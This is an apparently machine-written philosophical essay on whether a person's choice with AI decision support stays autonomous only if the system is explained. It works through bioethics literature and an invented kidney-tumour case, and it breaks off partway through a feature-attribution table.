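# Explanation, user understanding and autonomy in AI decision support

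## Autonomy, informed choice and AI decision support

In AI decision support, a person makes a decision using an AI system's output as one input. Examples in *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) range from hospital alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to language models that write a first draft for a person to revise. People use such systems for medical, financial, professional and private decisions. A common but disputed view is that these decisions remain a person's own only if the person understands how the system works. Giacobello (2025), in *Informed consent and bioethical advances in clinical settings*, holds that explicability is a "necessary precondition" of autonomy in AI-assisted medicine. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, from whom Giacobello takes the term, uses it to mean both that people can find out how a system works and that someone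 is accountable for how it works. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, argue from the law of consent that doctors must explain at least the core principles and risks of a decision-support tool to the patient, much as they would for an MRI scan.

In an invented case, a 60-year-old woman has a small tumour in one kidney. It may grow and spread, or it may never cause her problems. Surgery now would remove the tumour, but she would lose some kidney function and might have complications. She can instead choose monitoring, with a scan every six months and surgery later if the tumour grows. Her hospital offers patients an AI tool built from the records of earlier patients. She and her surgeon enter her age, scan and blood results, and the tool recommends surgery. She looks after her disabled husband, and she dreads weeks of recovery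 more than uncertainty. The surgeon would accept either option and leaves the decision to her.

Here the patient is both the user, who decides with the tool's help, and the affected person, whose life the decision changes. Often these are different people. If only the surgeon had consulted the tool before advising her, the surgeon would have been the user, and the patient might never have learned that the tool existed. Buijsman and colleagues mention a hiring manager, the user, who uses a résumé filter to cut 250 applicants, the affected persons, to five or six. A user needs information about the system to judge its advice before deciding, while an affected person mostly needs it afterwards, to understand or contest somebody else's decision. Buijsman and colleagues note that much of the earlier work on AI and autonomy concerns affected persons.

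Decision support also differs from automated decision-making, in which the output takes effect without anyone's judgement. If the hospital's software booked the operation by itself, the decision would be automated. A single system can do both. The résumé filter supports the manager's choice among the last six candidates, but if the manager never opens the other applications, those are in practice rejected automatically.

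### Competence and authenticity

Autonomy means governing one's decisions by one's own values, with the competence to act on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sorts the conditions philosophers propose into two families. Competence conditions include rational thought, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions require that the desires and values behind an action be the person's own and not come from manipulation or other distorting forces. The entry also distinguishes basic autonomy, which any plausible account must grant to most adults, from an ideal of complete authenticity that perhaps nobody reaches. Only basic autonomy is a fair standard for someone who uses an AI tool, since almost no decision, with or without a computer, would meet the ideal.

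An AI tool can undermine its user's competence by leaving her unable to tell good advice from bad. Buijsman and colleagues point out that a damaged shovel looks and feels damaged, and that radiologists learn the signs of a spoiled MRI scan and pause the machine when a patient fails to hold their breath. Most AI systems give no such signals. The word "surgery" looks the same on the screen whether the woman resembles thousands of earlier patients or hardly any, so she may reason well and still follow the tool when it is wrong. If competence means general powers of reasoning, she seems to have lost accuracy but kept her competence. Buijsman and colleagues, however, mean competence within a domain, which includes the ability to monitor one's own thinking and to know when to slow down. (Long reliance may also erode skill, but that is a separate worry.) Their argument depends on the missing signals,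 so it has less force against a tool that warns its user about unusual patients.

Authenticity is harder to define. Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin developed the influential view that a desire is a person's own if the person endorses it on reflection. Critics answer that manipulation can also produce the endorsement, which would then need a further endorsement, and so on without end. Beauchamp and Childress, in *Respect for Autonomy*, a chapter of their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, add that the test is too strict, since a shopper who buys a snack without ever having reflected on the desire for snacks would fail it. Other philosophers look at how a person came to hold a value. Buijsman and colleagues follow this historical approach and propose the modest condition that people must at least be able to become aware of a shift in their values. Otherwise they cannot ask whether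 the new value fits the rest of what they care about.

Suppose the tool in the patient's case ranks the options by ten-year survival. At first she cared most about being able to look after her husband, but after an hour with the survival figures she sees the choice as one about survival. She may have learned what she values by facing the decision, as people sometimes do. Beauchamp and Childress discuss a case, taken from the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, of a man who had long rejected invasive treatment at the end of life but then asked for it because he found that a few extra days mattered more to him than he had expected. The patient's change of priorities is a problem if she adopted the tool's ranking without realizing it.

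### Intention, understanding and freedom from control

Medical ethicists have worked out in some detail what makes a single decision autonomous, because doctors need consent before they operate. According to Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, patients give informed consent when they intentionally authorize a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free from control by others. Only consent requires authorization; the other three conditions describe any substantially autonomous choice. An informed choice, in this sense, is intentional, made with understanding of what matters to it, and free from controlling influence. Someone who picks a pension fund with a chatbot's help can make such a choice without authorizing anybody. Beauchamp and Childress use the same three conditions.

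An act is either intentional or not, and it is intentional only if it matches the person's own conception of it. A patient who presses "accept" believing she is closing a window has not chosen surgery. Understanding and freedom from control come in degrees, and Beauchamp and Childress require only a "substantial" amount of each. They set the threshold according to the kind of decision at stake, and they concede that the line can look arbitrary. They don't require more because people's actions are rarely, if ever, fully autonomous, and a standard of full understanding would leave patients with hardly any choices that others had to respect.

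Two of their cases show that a person can meet some of the conditions and fail others. In the first, a capable adult signs a consent form without reading it. This person may have autonomously decided to trust the physician, but has not autonomously authorized the procedure, because they lack material information about it. The same holds for a patient who tells her surgeon to do whatever the tool recommends. She may have chosen to rely on the tool, but that does not amount to an informed choice of surgery. When such deference still counts as self-government is a further question. In the second case, a woman with a bad disc wants to manage her pain with a brace, as she has done before. Her surgeon, who is eminent and the only one in the city suited to treat her, presses her to have an operation. When the surgeon holds out the consent form, she finds herself psychologically unable to refuse,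 and more facts about the operation would not have helped her.

DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Autonomy*, treat persuasion, the honest use of reasons, as harmless to autonomy and perhaps helpful to it, unlike controlling influences such as deception and motivational manipulation. Deception means deliberately causing someone to believe what one thinks is false, and omitting a risk that the listener would expect to hear about can be enough. Motivational manipulation means intentionally getting people to act on desires that they would not, on reflection, consider sufficient reason to act. These definitions fit a developer who hides a known risk or designs a screen to exploit users' guilt. They fit less well when a tool unintentionally shifts a user's priorities. Buijsman and colleagues point out that some accounts of manipulation require only carelessness, and on those accounts an unintended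 shift could also count as manipulation.

DeGrazia and Millum also dissent on how much a patient must understand. In their view, valid consent requires fair disclosure, but the patient need only grasp that she is consenting, how one signals consent, and what she is allowing the other person to do. They imagine a man, Diego, who lets a friend crack his sore neck. Neither of them knows that the twist is dangerous, and Diego's consent seems valid. If an osteopath who knows the danger does the same thing without telling him, Diego's consent seems invalid, although he understands exactly as much as he did with his friend. The difference is that the osteopath used her knowledge to control his decision. Gutmann Koch (2024), by contrast, wants the law to add a test of comprehension, because patients now agree to major procedures with little grasp of the risks, even after legally adequate disclosure.

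Part of this disagreement goes away if we follow Faden and Beauchamp in separating whether a consent satisfies an institution's rules from whether it is an autonomous act. In their example, a 19-year-old gives a kidney to her injured twin after long thought and full discussion, in a state where the age of consent to surgery is 21. Her decision is autonomous, but her consent is legally ineffective. The reverse happens when a patient signs a form that means nothing to her. DeGrazia and Millum are asking when a doctor may permissibly go ahead, and they grant that a good decision may take much more understanding than a valid consent. So even if they are right that valid consent requires little understanding, it doesn't follow that a person who barely understood an AI tool made an informed choice with it.

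Walker raises a more basic objection in *Medical Ethics Needs a New View of Autonomy*, arguing that medical ethics should respect autonomous people and that it is a mistake to assess how autonomous individual choices are at all. Assessing individual choices is still useful for AI advice, because a tool can undermine one decision without damaging the person's general capacities. It is less useful for changes that build up over years of use.

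### Disclosure, transparency, explanation and understanding

Writers on AI often use these words loosely. Amann and colleagues note that many treat "transparency" and "interpretability" as synonyms for explainability. The differences matter here because a hospital can provide one without giving the patient the next.

Disclosure is giving a person information about a system, whether or not the person reads or understands it. Suppose the woman with the tumour receives a leaflet with the sentence "We use artificial intelligence to support your care." This discloses the use of AI but leaves the tool as opaque to her as before. Transparency is the degree to which information about a system is available to a given person, and it can be high for an engineer and low for a patient. Suppose the hospital now puts up a page in plain language about who built the tool, which hospitals' records went into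 it, and how often its recommendations have turned out well for patients of her age. The tool is now much more transparent to her, but she still has no account of why it recommended surgery in her case.

Such an account is an explanation, and Amann and colleagues distinguish two levels of explanation. The first covers how a system reaches its conclusions in general, such as a ranking of the inputs that matter most. The second covers which features mattered for one particular output. Ordinary laboratory tests offer only the first, because doctors know the chemistry behind a blood test but cannot explain an individual result. If the tool's screen now shows that the size of the tumour and the patient's age counted most towards "surgery" for her, she has a second-level explanation. But she cannot check whether it is faithful, that is, whether it reflects what actually produced the output.

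She may also find the explanation sensible but be unable to use it. Understanding is the ability to use information correctly, for instance to predict when a system will fail. If she cannot tell whether a slightly smaller tumour would change the recommendation, or whether the tool performs poorly for patients with blood results like hers, she only feels that she has understood the explanation.

Understanding can also exist without disclosure. Faden and Beauchamp give the example of a physician who undergoes a procedure she already knows well. She can give well-informed consent even though nobody has told her anything. An engineer who helped build the kidney tool would be in the same position.

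### What the claim about disclosure assumes

Participants in this debate tend to conflate two claims. The first, which Giacobello holds, is that explanation is necessary for an autonomous choice. The second is that disclosure preserves informed choice, so that if people are told how the system works, the decision remains theirs. Policies that rely on notices and explanations depend on the second claim, which requires five linked assumptions.

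1. Someone gives the user information about the system.
2. The information is true, and it is relevant to the decision.
3. The user understands it.
4. With that understanding, the user judges the system's advice better than before.
5. The user remains free to reject the advice.

The claim fails if any link breaks. The user may still have reached understanding another way, as the physician did, and so made an informed choice, but in that case disclosure did not preserve it.

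The second link is demanding because the relevance of information depends on both the setting and the person. Amann and colleagues describe a model from Mount Sinai hospital in New York that seemed to identify high-risk patients from X-rays but had learned to recognize the machine that staff used for the sickest ones. An accuracy figure from Mount Sinai would have been true but useless to a patient anywhere else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* lists three legal standards for what a doctor must disclose: what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would find pertinent, and what this particular patient would find pertinent given her own idea of a good life. If the kidney tool takes no account of recovery time, a surgeon who followed custom might never mention this omission, even though it may be the most important fact about the tool for a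 woman with a husband to look after.

Strengthening one link can also weaken another. The same entry notes that a form listing every serious risk can grow so long that it inhibits comprehension, so more effort at the first link may weaken the third. Nor does achieving the third link guarantee the fourth. The patient might fully understand that the tool weighs age and tumour size, yet be no better able to judge whether it is wrong about her. A warning that few of the earlier patients had blood results like hers would help more, though it explains almost nothing about how the tool works.

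The fifth link can fail even when the other four hold. The woman with the bad disc knew what she wanted but could not say no. Institutions can put professionals in a similar position. Buijsman and colleagues describe NarxCare, a system that screens the medication histories of patients who ask for opioids and predicts whether they might be addicted. Painkillers that a patient bought for a pet can count towards the prediction. A doctor might see that a pet's prescriptions account for a patient's score and rightly conclude that the warning is mistaken. But doctors who prescribe more than the system advises risk being labelled overprescribers, losing their licence and even being prosecuted.

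## Does an autonomous choice require an explanation?

The argument that an autonomous choice requires an explanation has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A choice is autonomous only if the chooser understands what is material to it.
2. When a person relies on an AI system's recommendation, how the system produced the recommendation is material to the choice.
3. Without an explanation, the person does not understand how the system produced it.
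4. So without an explanation, the person's choice is not autonomous.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. Premise 1 restates Faden and Beauchamp's condition that every substantially autonomous choice requires understanding. Premise 3 holds for almost every user, with exceptions such as the engineer who helped build the kidney tool. Premise 2 is the doubtful one, because "how the system produced the recommendation" covers several kinds of fact.

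An explanation may cover the mechanism, meaning which of the patient's details counted and how the model combined them. It may also cover the evidence behind the tool, such as whose records the developers used and how often the tool has been right about similar patients, or the goal by which the tool ranks the options. A fact is material to a choice, roughly, if learning it could give the chooser good reason to choose differently. If the woman with the kidney tumour learned that the tool had often been wrong about women of her age, she might well decide on monitoring. It is harder to see how learning that the size of her tumour had a weight of 0.4 in the calculation would affect her choice.

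Writers on medical AI disagree about whether doctors and patients need to know how a system works. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 papers from six years of this debate and found no consensus and no trend towards one (*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, 2025).

### Treatments that nobody can explain

The best-known reason for doubting premise 2 comes from the philosopher Alex John London, who points out that doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. In a passage that Blackman and Veerapen quote, London describes medicine's knowledge of underlying causes as "in its infancy" and argues that rigorous testing is often more reliable than the theories meant to explain its results. Psychiatrists prescribe lithium to stabilize mood, although nobody fully knows why it works. Other papers in the review add the examples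 of the painkiller acetaminophen, the diabetes drug metformin and gastric bypass surgery. If doctors may responsibly rely on such treatments because trials support them, London sees no reason to treat a well-tested but opaque model differently.

London is writing about what doctors may use, but the point also applies to what patients must know. According to one paper in the review, informed consent has always required patients to know an intervention's risks and benefits, but never how it works. A patient who takes lithium knowing its likely benefits and possible harms has made an informed choice, and it would be odd to deny that her choice is autonomous because pharmacologists do not yet fully understand how the drug works.

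*Black-box assisted medical decisions* (Chan, 2023) defends the opposite view, that respect for a patient's autonomy and dignity requires a doctor to be able to explain a diagnosis or recommendation. Chan thinks the comparison with lithium fails, because a doctor who prescribes lithium knows why she chose it for this patient, even if she doesn't know why it works. If very few people in the trials shared the patient's age or ethnicity, for instance, she could decide against it. A doctor who passes on an opaque model's output doesn't know what counted in favour of it.

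This is a good reply, because premise 2 is about recommendations and the lithium example is about treatments. The woman with the tumour understands how surgery works but wants to know why the tool recommends it for her. But Chan's own illustration doesn't depend on how the model reaches its recommendation. Blackman and Veerapen point out that a clinician can compare a patient with the people in a model's training data just as she would compare the patient with the subjects of a drug trial. She needs a description of the data to do this, but the model can remain opaque.

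Blackman and Veerapen also compare opaque AI with two familiar kinds of diagnosis. Doctors call an illness idiopathic when they cannot find its cause, and they diagnose some conditions only by ruling out the alternatives. Patients consent to treatment after both kinds of diagnosis, and Blackman and Veerapen found no literature that treats this consent as defective. They argue that when an AI recommends a treatment, a clinician who has other knowledge to draw on can give the patient her own reasons, whether or not the tool supplies any. If she has no such knowledge, she couldn't assess the tool's explanation anyway and would have to rely on how the tool performed in testing.

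The second half of this argument overlooks that someone with no opinion about the right answer can still recognize an absurd reason for it. The Mount Sinai model, for example, had learned to recognize an X-ray machine. A doctor who had no idea whether a patient was at high risk could have dismissed the model's warning on learning that it was based on the machine. So the mechanism can be material when it exposes a fault. But the fact that matters to the doctor is the model's unreliability, which a trial at a hospital with different machines could also have shown her.

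Test results are a good substitute for explanation only if they apply to the patient. One paper in the review objects that results are less likely to hold in new settings for AI models than for drugs. Its example is a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that did better than expert ophthalmologists during training. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images that the model could not grade. A patient there would have learned little from the model's original accuracy figure. Doctors and patients therefore have a reason to ask for evidence of how a model performs where it is used, which an explanation of one output would not necessarily provide.

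Researchers also disagree about whether requiring explanations would make AI systems less accurate. Some suspect that explainable models are less accurate and call the preference for them a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, defend interpretable systems against this charge, partly because clinicians may prefer them to more accurate black boxes. Blackman and Veerapen offer a mathematical argument on the other side. Explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so requiring explainability can never improve the best achievable performance and may reduce it. This is true, but hospitals have to choose among models that already exist. Blackman and Veerapen grant that a particular explainable model may outperform a particular opaque one, so their argument does not show that any given patient would be worse off for having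 an explanation.

Chan also wants explanations because patients who understand an upsetting diagnosis may be less likely to deny it, and because there is evidence that patients whose questions are answered are more likely to keep to their treatment. Chan would still allow opaque AI when a doctor can independently confirm its suggestion, as a writer does with a spellchecker, or when a patient's situation is desperate. Most of this concerns good care more than autonomy, since a doctor can be curt and discouraging and still tell a patient everything she needs for her decision.

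### Human advisers are opaque too

People also take advice from other people, whose brains they cannot inspect. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics of opaque AI hold it to a standard that human decision-makers do not meet. They quote a researcher who says that people often judge an applicant within seconds, largely by whether they like them, so a well-groomed young person is more likely to get a loan than a dishevelled one. The loan officer may sincerely give other reasons, because people are often wrong about their own motives and good at inventing a rationale afterwards.

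Zerilli and colleagues favour a right to an explanation of decisions, but they object to demands to inspect what they call the "innards" of a system. When people justify a decision, even after months of thought, they usually name the decisive factor and defend it in a few sentences. Zerilli and colleagues want the same kind of explanation from AI. They borrow the "intentional stance" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that we can explain and predict a system's behaviour by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires, without knowing how it is built. We do this when we say that a chess program moved its queen because it wanted to protect the king.

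Some psychological evidence suggests a double standard. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes work by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people worry more about opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. If they are right, the feeling that a surgeon's advice is transparent and the tool's is not may be partly an illusion.

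In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill sets out the reasoning of Zerilli and colleagues in two premises and rejects it. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent. The second premise is open to doubt even if the first is true. If people and machines are equally opaque, perhaps we should expect better explanations for the decisions of both. Zerilli and colleagues could reply that nobody can make a brain much more transparent, but that would not excuse a developer who could easily make a model more transparent.

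Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) develop this reply in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, where they defend a double standard with two arguments. The first begins with the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, in which 189 people died. Software on the aircraft adjusted the plane's angle using data from a single sensor. When the sensor malfunctioned, the software pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the software "believed" that the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct this. That account leaves out the fact investigators most need to know, that the design allowed one faulty sensor to cause a disaster.

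Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that design can matter in explaining people's behaviour as well. If a patient with a neurological disorder shouts obscenities, we should explain this by the disorder, not by a desire to insult anybody. But neuroscience can rarely provide such explanations, whereas engineers can often find out how software works and change it. Günther and Kasirzadeh infer that we are more responsible for how algorithms decide than for how other people do, and should by default hold algorithms to a higher standard.

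Günther and Kasirzadeh's second argument is about systems with no recognizable reasons for their outputs. They imagine a neural network that detects dogs in pictures from 1,200 input features, each representing the colour of a pixel. A decisive feature might be one pixel's value to the seventh power, divided by the cube of another, then multiplied by a third value and the cube root of a fourth. No belief about dogs corresponds to this quantity. Software can produce an approximate explanation in ordinary words, but nobody can check whether it is faithful to the original. They conclude that only the design of such systems can be explained. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, holds that approximations can still improve users' working understanding of a system.

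Both arguments give developers and investigators good reason to examine designs, but they give less support to premise 2, which concerns what the person making a choice must understand. A passenger does not need a circuit diagram to decide whether to fly, though she would want to know that one broken sensor could bring down the plane. She can understand that risk without following the software's calculations.

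Human reason-giving also differs from AI explanation in how it affects the decision itself. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, point out that a judge or official who must give reasons tends to decide more slowly and carefully, and to look for a decision that good reasons can support. So a duty to give reasons can improve human decisions even when the stated reasons don't fully match the person's psychology. An explanation generated for users after a model has produced its output has no such effect on the model. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think that these explanations mostly strengthen the decision-maker's authority. If they are right, human reason-giving is a poor guide to what AI explanations will achieve.

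The comparison with people counts against premise 2 if the premise is about mechanism. A patient who follows her surgeon's advice doesn't know how the surgeon's brain produced it, and we don't usually think this makes her choice less autonomous. But a surgeon normally gives more than a bare recommendation. The patient can ask what the surgeon was trying to achieve, and mention her husband if the answer leaves him out.

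### A goal the patient may not share

McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, examines advice from systems with a built-in goal, using the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which generated treatment recommendations for cancer patients. Medical facts alone cannot rank treatments. To rank them, a system must give some outcomes more weight than others, and it might, for example, favour a longer life even if it involves more suffering. McDougall warns that if such value judgements are fixed and hidden, medicine risks a return to paternalism, with the computer replacing the doctor as the one who knows best. She wants systems that can respond to individual patients' values and help clinicians discuss them.

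The tool's goal is clearly material for the woman with the tumour. Suppose again that the tool ranks the options by ten-year survival, while she cares more about being able to look after her husband over the next few months. Once she knows that the ranking is based on ten-year survival, she may choose monitoring without doubting any of the tool's predictions.

But she does not need an explanation of the model to learn this. The hospital could tell her that the tool ranks options by ten-year survival and ignores recovery time. A list of the most influential inputs would be less useful, because it might show that her age and the size of her tumour favoured surgery without telling her that "favoured" meant "improved survival". So McDougall's argument supports a duty to disclose the tool's goal, but it doesn't show that patients need to understand how the model works.

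A well-known medical AI model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Doctors were treating asthmatic patients more aggressively in intensive care, which lowered their death rate. Many writers treat the prediction as an error that an explanation would expose, since asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. London replies, in a passage that Blackman and Veerapen quote, that this complaint assumes the model was meant to measure risk independently of current medical practice, while its data recorded deaths under that practice. The prediction could be an accurate forecast but a disastrous guide to who needs intensive care. A doctor would avoid misusing it if she knew that the model predicted deaths under current care, even if she never saw its weights.

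Sometimes nobody can simply state a tool's goal. If developers train a tool to imitate surgeons' past decisions, it may learn priorities that nobody ever wrote down. To find out how the tool trades survival against recovery, someone would have to vary the inputs and study the results, or look inside the model. They may therefore need an explanation to discover the goal, but the patient only needs to know what the goal is.

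One reply to McDougall is that a tool only gives advice, and the patient and doctor can bring in her values afterwards. How well this works depends on the output. If the tool gives separate estimates for survival, complications and recovery time, the patient can weigh them herself. If it gives only a ranking, the estimates are already combined with a value judgement, and she can't easily separate the two. Chan thinks a doctor could still describe roughly what side effects each listed treatment brings, but adds that the patient may find it hard to balance the options by her own priorities without knowing why the AI recommends one of them. Chan also notes that patients differ in what they want to know. Some ask about pain, while others ask about mental clarity or sexual function. If patients were told the tool's goal, they could each see whether the ranking took their concern into account.

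### When somebody else makes the decision

The numbered argument does not apply directly to affected persons. A job applicant rejected by an algorithm has not made a choice on its advice, so an explanation has no informed choice to protect. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, argues that opacity can still damage such a person's autonomy, because it keeps them from knowing how to influence decisions that shape their life.

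Vaassen starts from a causal account of explanation. One factor explains an outcome if changing that factor, while holding the other causes fixed, goes with a change in the outcome or its probability. For example, an applicant's poor references explain her rejection if better references would have got her the job. A system is opaque to a person to the extent that the person is not in a position to grasp such explanations. On this account, not knowing how to affect a system's decisions is part of what it means for the system to be opaque.

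Vaassen isolates this problem by imagining GOV-1, an algorithm that selects candidates for all government jobs from a questionnaire. It chooses better candidates than any human team or rival program. Applicants can ask for a second, non-AI review, the government answers for mistakes, and the public trusts the system. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers, so a student who hopes for a government career can't tell whether to work for high grades, go on an international exchange or stay in the student union. She also can't judge how much of her family life or friendships she would have to give up for the career. Autonomy here means control over the course of one's life, which is broader than informed choice about a single treatment.

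The student doesn't need to know much about the mechanism. Vaassen compares her to someone who knows that turning a knob makes the music louder but not how the knob is connected to the speaker. Learning that her application had activated node 64879508 in a network would not help her. She needs patterns that hold across many situations, for instance that candidates without a degree almost never succeed. Researchers can look for these by changing the inputs and recording the outputs, without examining the model's internals. Vaassen acknowledges that researchers using such methods can mistake correlation for causation. The methods may also recommend the "smallest" change that would have altered the result, although a change that is small for one applicant, such as moving to another district, may be impossible for another.

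The argument is about access to causes, so it applies equally to a secretive human committee. It therefore avoids the double standard that worries Zerilli and colleagues.

Even if explanations are valuable, it doesn't follow that people have a right to them. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, takes this point from the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh. A right burdens whoever must provide the explanation, such as a bank or a public authority, so the case for it must be strong enough to justify that burden. Taylor counts Vredenburgh among the writers who have made autonomy central to the discussion. The argument from autonomy is that a person who learns why a bank refused her mortgage can try to improve her next application. Even when she cannot change the reason, as when an insurer rejects her for an existing illness, she can look for another insurer or vote for a different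 healthcare system.

Taylor thinks this case faces three problems. First, with complex systems it may be impossible to reliably identify the factors that made the difference. Second, people sometimes also want to know why a factor counted. For example, a bank's model might penalize a short loan history because it indicates how responsibly someone borrows, or merely because it goes with being poor, which would be less fair. But software doesn't have reasons the way a person does, so the request may not make sense. Third, to meet such demands, institutions would have to reveal far more than anyone ever asked of bank managers or actuaries.

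Taylor therefore proposes that we judge automated decisions mainly by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich or produces racist results, that is enough to condemn it, however it works internally. This approach is attractive for detecting unfairness, which often shows up only across many cases, but it does less for the individual. Vaassen stipulates that GOV-1 selects the best candidates, so it would pass an evaluation of its outcomes, but the student would still not know how to prepare. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well judging outcomes would serve each aim of explanation, including protecting autonomy.

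Taylor's first problem threatens Vaassen's proposal, since testing inputs and outputs may not reveal stable patterns in a very complex system. The second problem doesn't, because the student can plan her education around the fact that exchanges improve her chances, even if there is no further reason why they do.

Lara (2025), in *Personal autonomy as an ethical foundation for opaque algorithmic decision systems*, accepts that opacity in principle erodes the autonomy of the people a decision affects, but argues that some opaque systems are still permissible. Other scholars hold that failing to explain important decisions attacks a person's dignity. Lara reinterprets the criteria behind that view, concludes that the demand for transparency should be somewhat flexible, and derives three principles for regulating opaque systems. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*,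 reaches a similar position by treating explicability as a *prima facie* duty, which holds unless a more important consideration overrides it. Such considerations might include more accurate diagnosis, speed in an emergency, or the privacy of job applicants. Cheon adds that a trade-off is legitimate only if the people affected accept it.

On these views, it can be right to use a system that reduces someone's autonomy to a degree. A defender of the numbered argument could agree, because the argument is about when a choice is autonomous and leaves open what institutions may do about it. But while saving many lives may justify the use of an opaque system, it doesn't make anyone's choice better informed.

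### Three cases

Suppose first that the hospital gives the woman with the tumour a sealed device that predicts whether such tumours will spread. It has been right for 99 of every 100 patients, and she knows this. Nobody can say how it works. If the mechanism were material, she could not make an autonomous choice with the device's help. Yet she knows what the prediction means and how far to trust it, and she can weigh it against her dread of surgery. This looks like substantial understanding, which is all that premise 1 requires on Faden and Beauchamp's account.

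The overall figure could still mislead her. Imagine that 5 of the 100 patients have unusual blood results like hers and that the single error was about one of them. The device is then right 99 per cent of the time overall but 80 per cent of the time for her group, though five patients are too few to be confident of that figure. The lower accuracy for her group is a material fact, and it comes from the device's record. An explanation of the mechanism might also help her by showing that her own case was one of the exceptions, but a choice can be autonomous without every useful piece of information.

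Suppose a specialist, rather than the device, looks at the scan and says that the tumour will grow. She has been right about as often as the device, but she can't say how she knows. If the patient may rely on the specialist, it is hard to see why the patient may not rely on the device. Günther and Kasirzadeh could say that people designed the device and are responsible for its design. This gives the makers a reason to investigate the device, but the patient's understanding is the same in both cases. The specialist has the advantage that she can notice in conversation that the patient cares about something other than growth. On the other hand, a hospital can test the device on thousands of old scans, and few specialists would agree to such a test. Whether the patient still governs herself when she follows either of them is partly a question about authority, on which the philosopher Joseph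 Raz has an influential theory.

Finally, suppose a tool gives a detailed explanation that leaves out its goal. The explanation faithfully lists every input that counted towards "surgery" but doesn't mention that the tool ranks treatments by ten-year survival. The woman reads the list, understands it and agrees to surgery, believing that the tool has found the option that best fits her life. Her choice rests on a mistake about something material, so it is not an informed choice of surgery. If the developer hid the goal on purpose, she may also have been deceived, in which case her choice also fails the condition of freedom from control.

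### A strong and a weak claim

The claim that autonomy requires explanation has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, a person who uses an AI's advice chooses autonomously only if they understand how the model produced that particular output. The sealed device, the specialist and the patient who takes lithium are all counterexamples. A defender could insist that nobody in these cases chooses autonomously, but then many ordinary medical choices would also fail the standard, and it would not identify a problem specific to AI.

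On the weak reading, which is much more plausible, the person needs to understand what the recommendation aims at and how far to trust it in a case like theirs. This still requires more than a leaflet announcing that the hospital uses AI or an accuracy figure from another hospital. The person needs to understand the mechanism only if there is no other way to find these things out. If a tool is too new to have a track record, for example, its user may have to examine the grounds for each recommendation or treat the output as a guess.

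Both readings concern what is necessary for an autonomous choice, and neither gives a condition that guarantees one. Even if the strong reading were true, a patient who receives an explanation might not choose autonomously, as the tool with the concealed goal shows. A patient who meets the weak reading's condition by knowing the tool's goal and its record might not choose autonomously either, because she may be unable to refuse her surgeon.

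## What disclosure and explanation methods can tell a user

Developers and hospitals usually disclose how an AI system operates, what data it uses, and how it produced a particular output. A very simple version of the kidney tool is enough to show how much of this information helps a user find out what a recommendation is meant to achieve and how far to trust it.

Suppose the tool uses only three facts about a patient and computes a score from them:

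score = 4 × tumour size in cm + 0.1 × age in years − 2 × frailty grade

The frailty grade is the surgeon's rating of how weak the patient is, starting at 1. The tool advises surgery at a score of 10 or more and monitoring below that. The woman has a 2 cm tumour, is 60 years old and has frailty grade 1, so she scores 8 + 6 − 2 = 12. Most real models are far more complicated, but with this one we can check by hand whether an explanation is correct.

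### Operation, data and output

If the hospital prints the formula in its leaflet, the woman learns how the tool works, including what it takes into account and, more usefully, what it ignores. The formula leaves out her husband, her recovery time and her blood results. But she can't tell from it why a centimetre of tumour is worth four points, or whether patients who score 12 do better with surgery. General descriptions of larger systems are usually much vaguer. Someone who reads that a chatbot is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text learns almost nothing about whether to take its advice on a kidney tumour.

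Users can learn different things from information about data, depending on whose data it covers. A description of the training data helps them judge whether the tool learned from people like them. Suppose the developers used the records of 4,000 patients. If only 12 had blood results like the woman's, she has a reason to be cautious. If 2,000 did, the developers had enough data to do well for patients like her, but she doesn't know whether they succeeded. The hospital may have recorded outcomes carelessly, or the three inputs may not capture whatever makes these patients different.

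A copy of the data entered about her helps the woman check what information the tool has and whether it is right. Suppose a clerk typed 2 cm when the scan showed 1.4 cm. With the correct figure, she would score 9.6 and the tool would advise monitoring. She can catch this mistake without knowing anything about models, so this copy may be the most useful thing the hospital can easily show her. She may also want to know who else receives her data, but this won't help her judge the advice.

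Finally, the hospital can disclose how the tool arrived at "surgery" in her case. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (XAI is short for explainable AI), sorts the common types of explanation by the question a user might ask. Feature attribution addresses "Why?" and "Why not?", counterfactual explanations address "What would have to change?", and example-based explanations address "What other cases are like this?" Haag pooled experiments on how such explanations affect people's decisions and found no significant difference between the types, although they give a user different information.

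### Three explanations of one score

Feature attribution divides a score among the inputs by comparing the patient with a baseline, often the average patient. Suppose the average patient in the tool's records is 50 years old, with a 1.5 cm tumour and frailty grade 1. The average patient scores 9, which is 3 points less than the woman.

| Input | Points for the woman | Points for the average patient | Attribution |
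|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour size | 8 | 6 | +2 |
| Age | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| Frailty | −2 | −2 | 0 |
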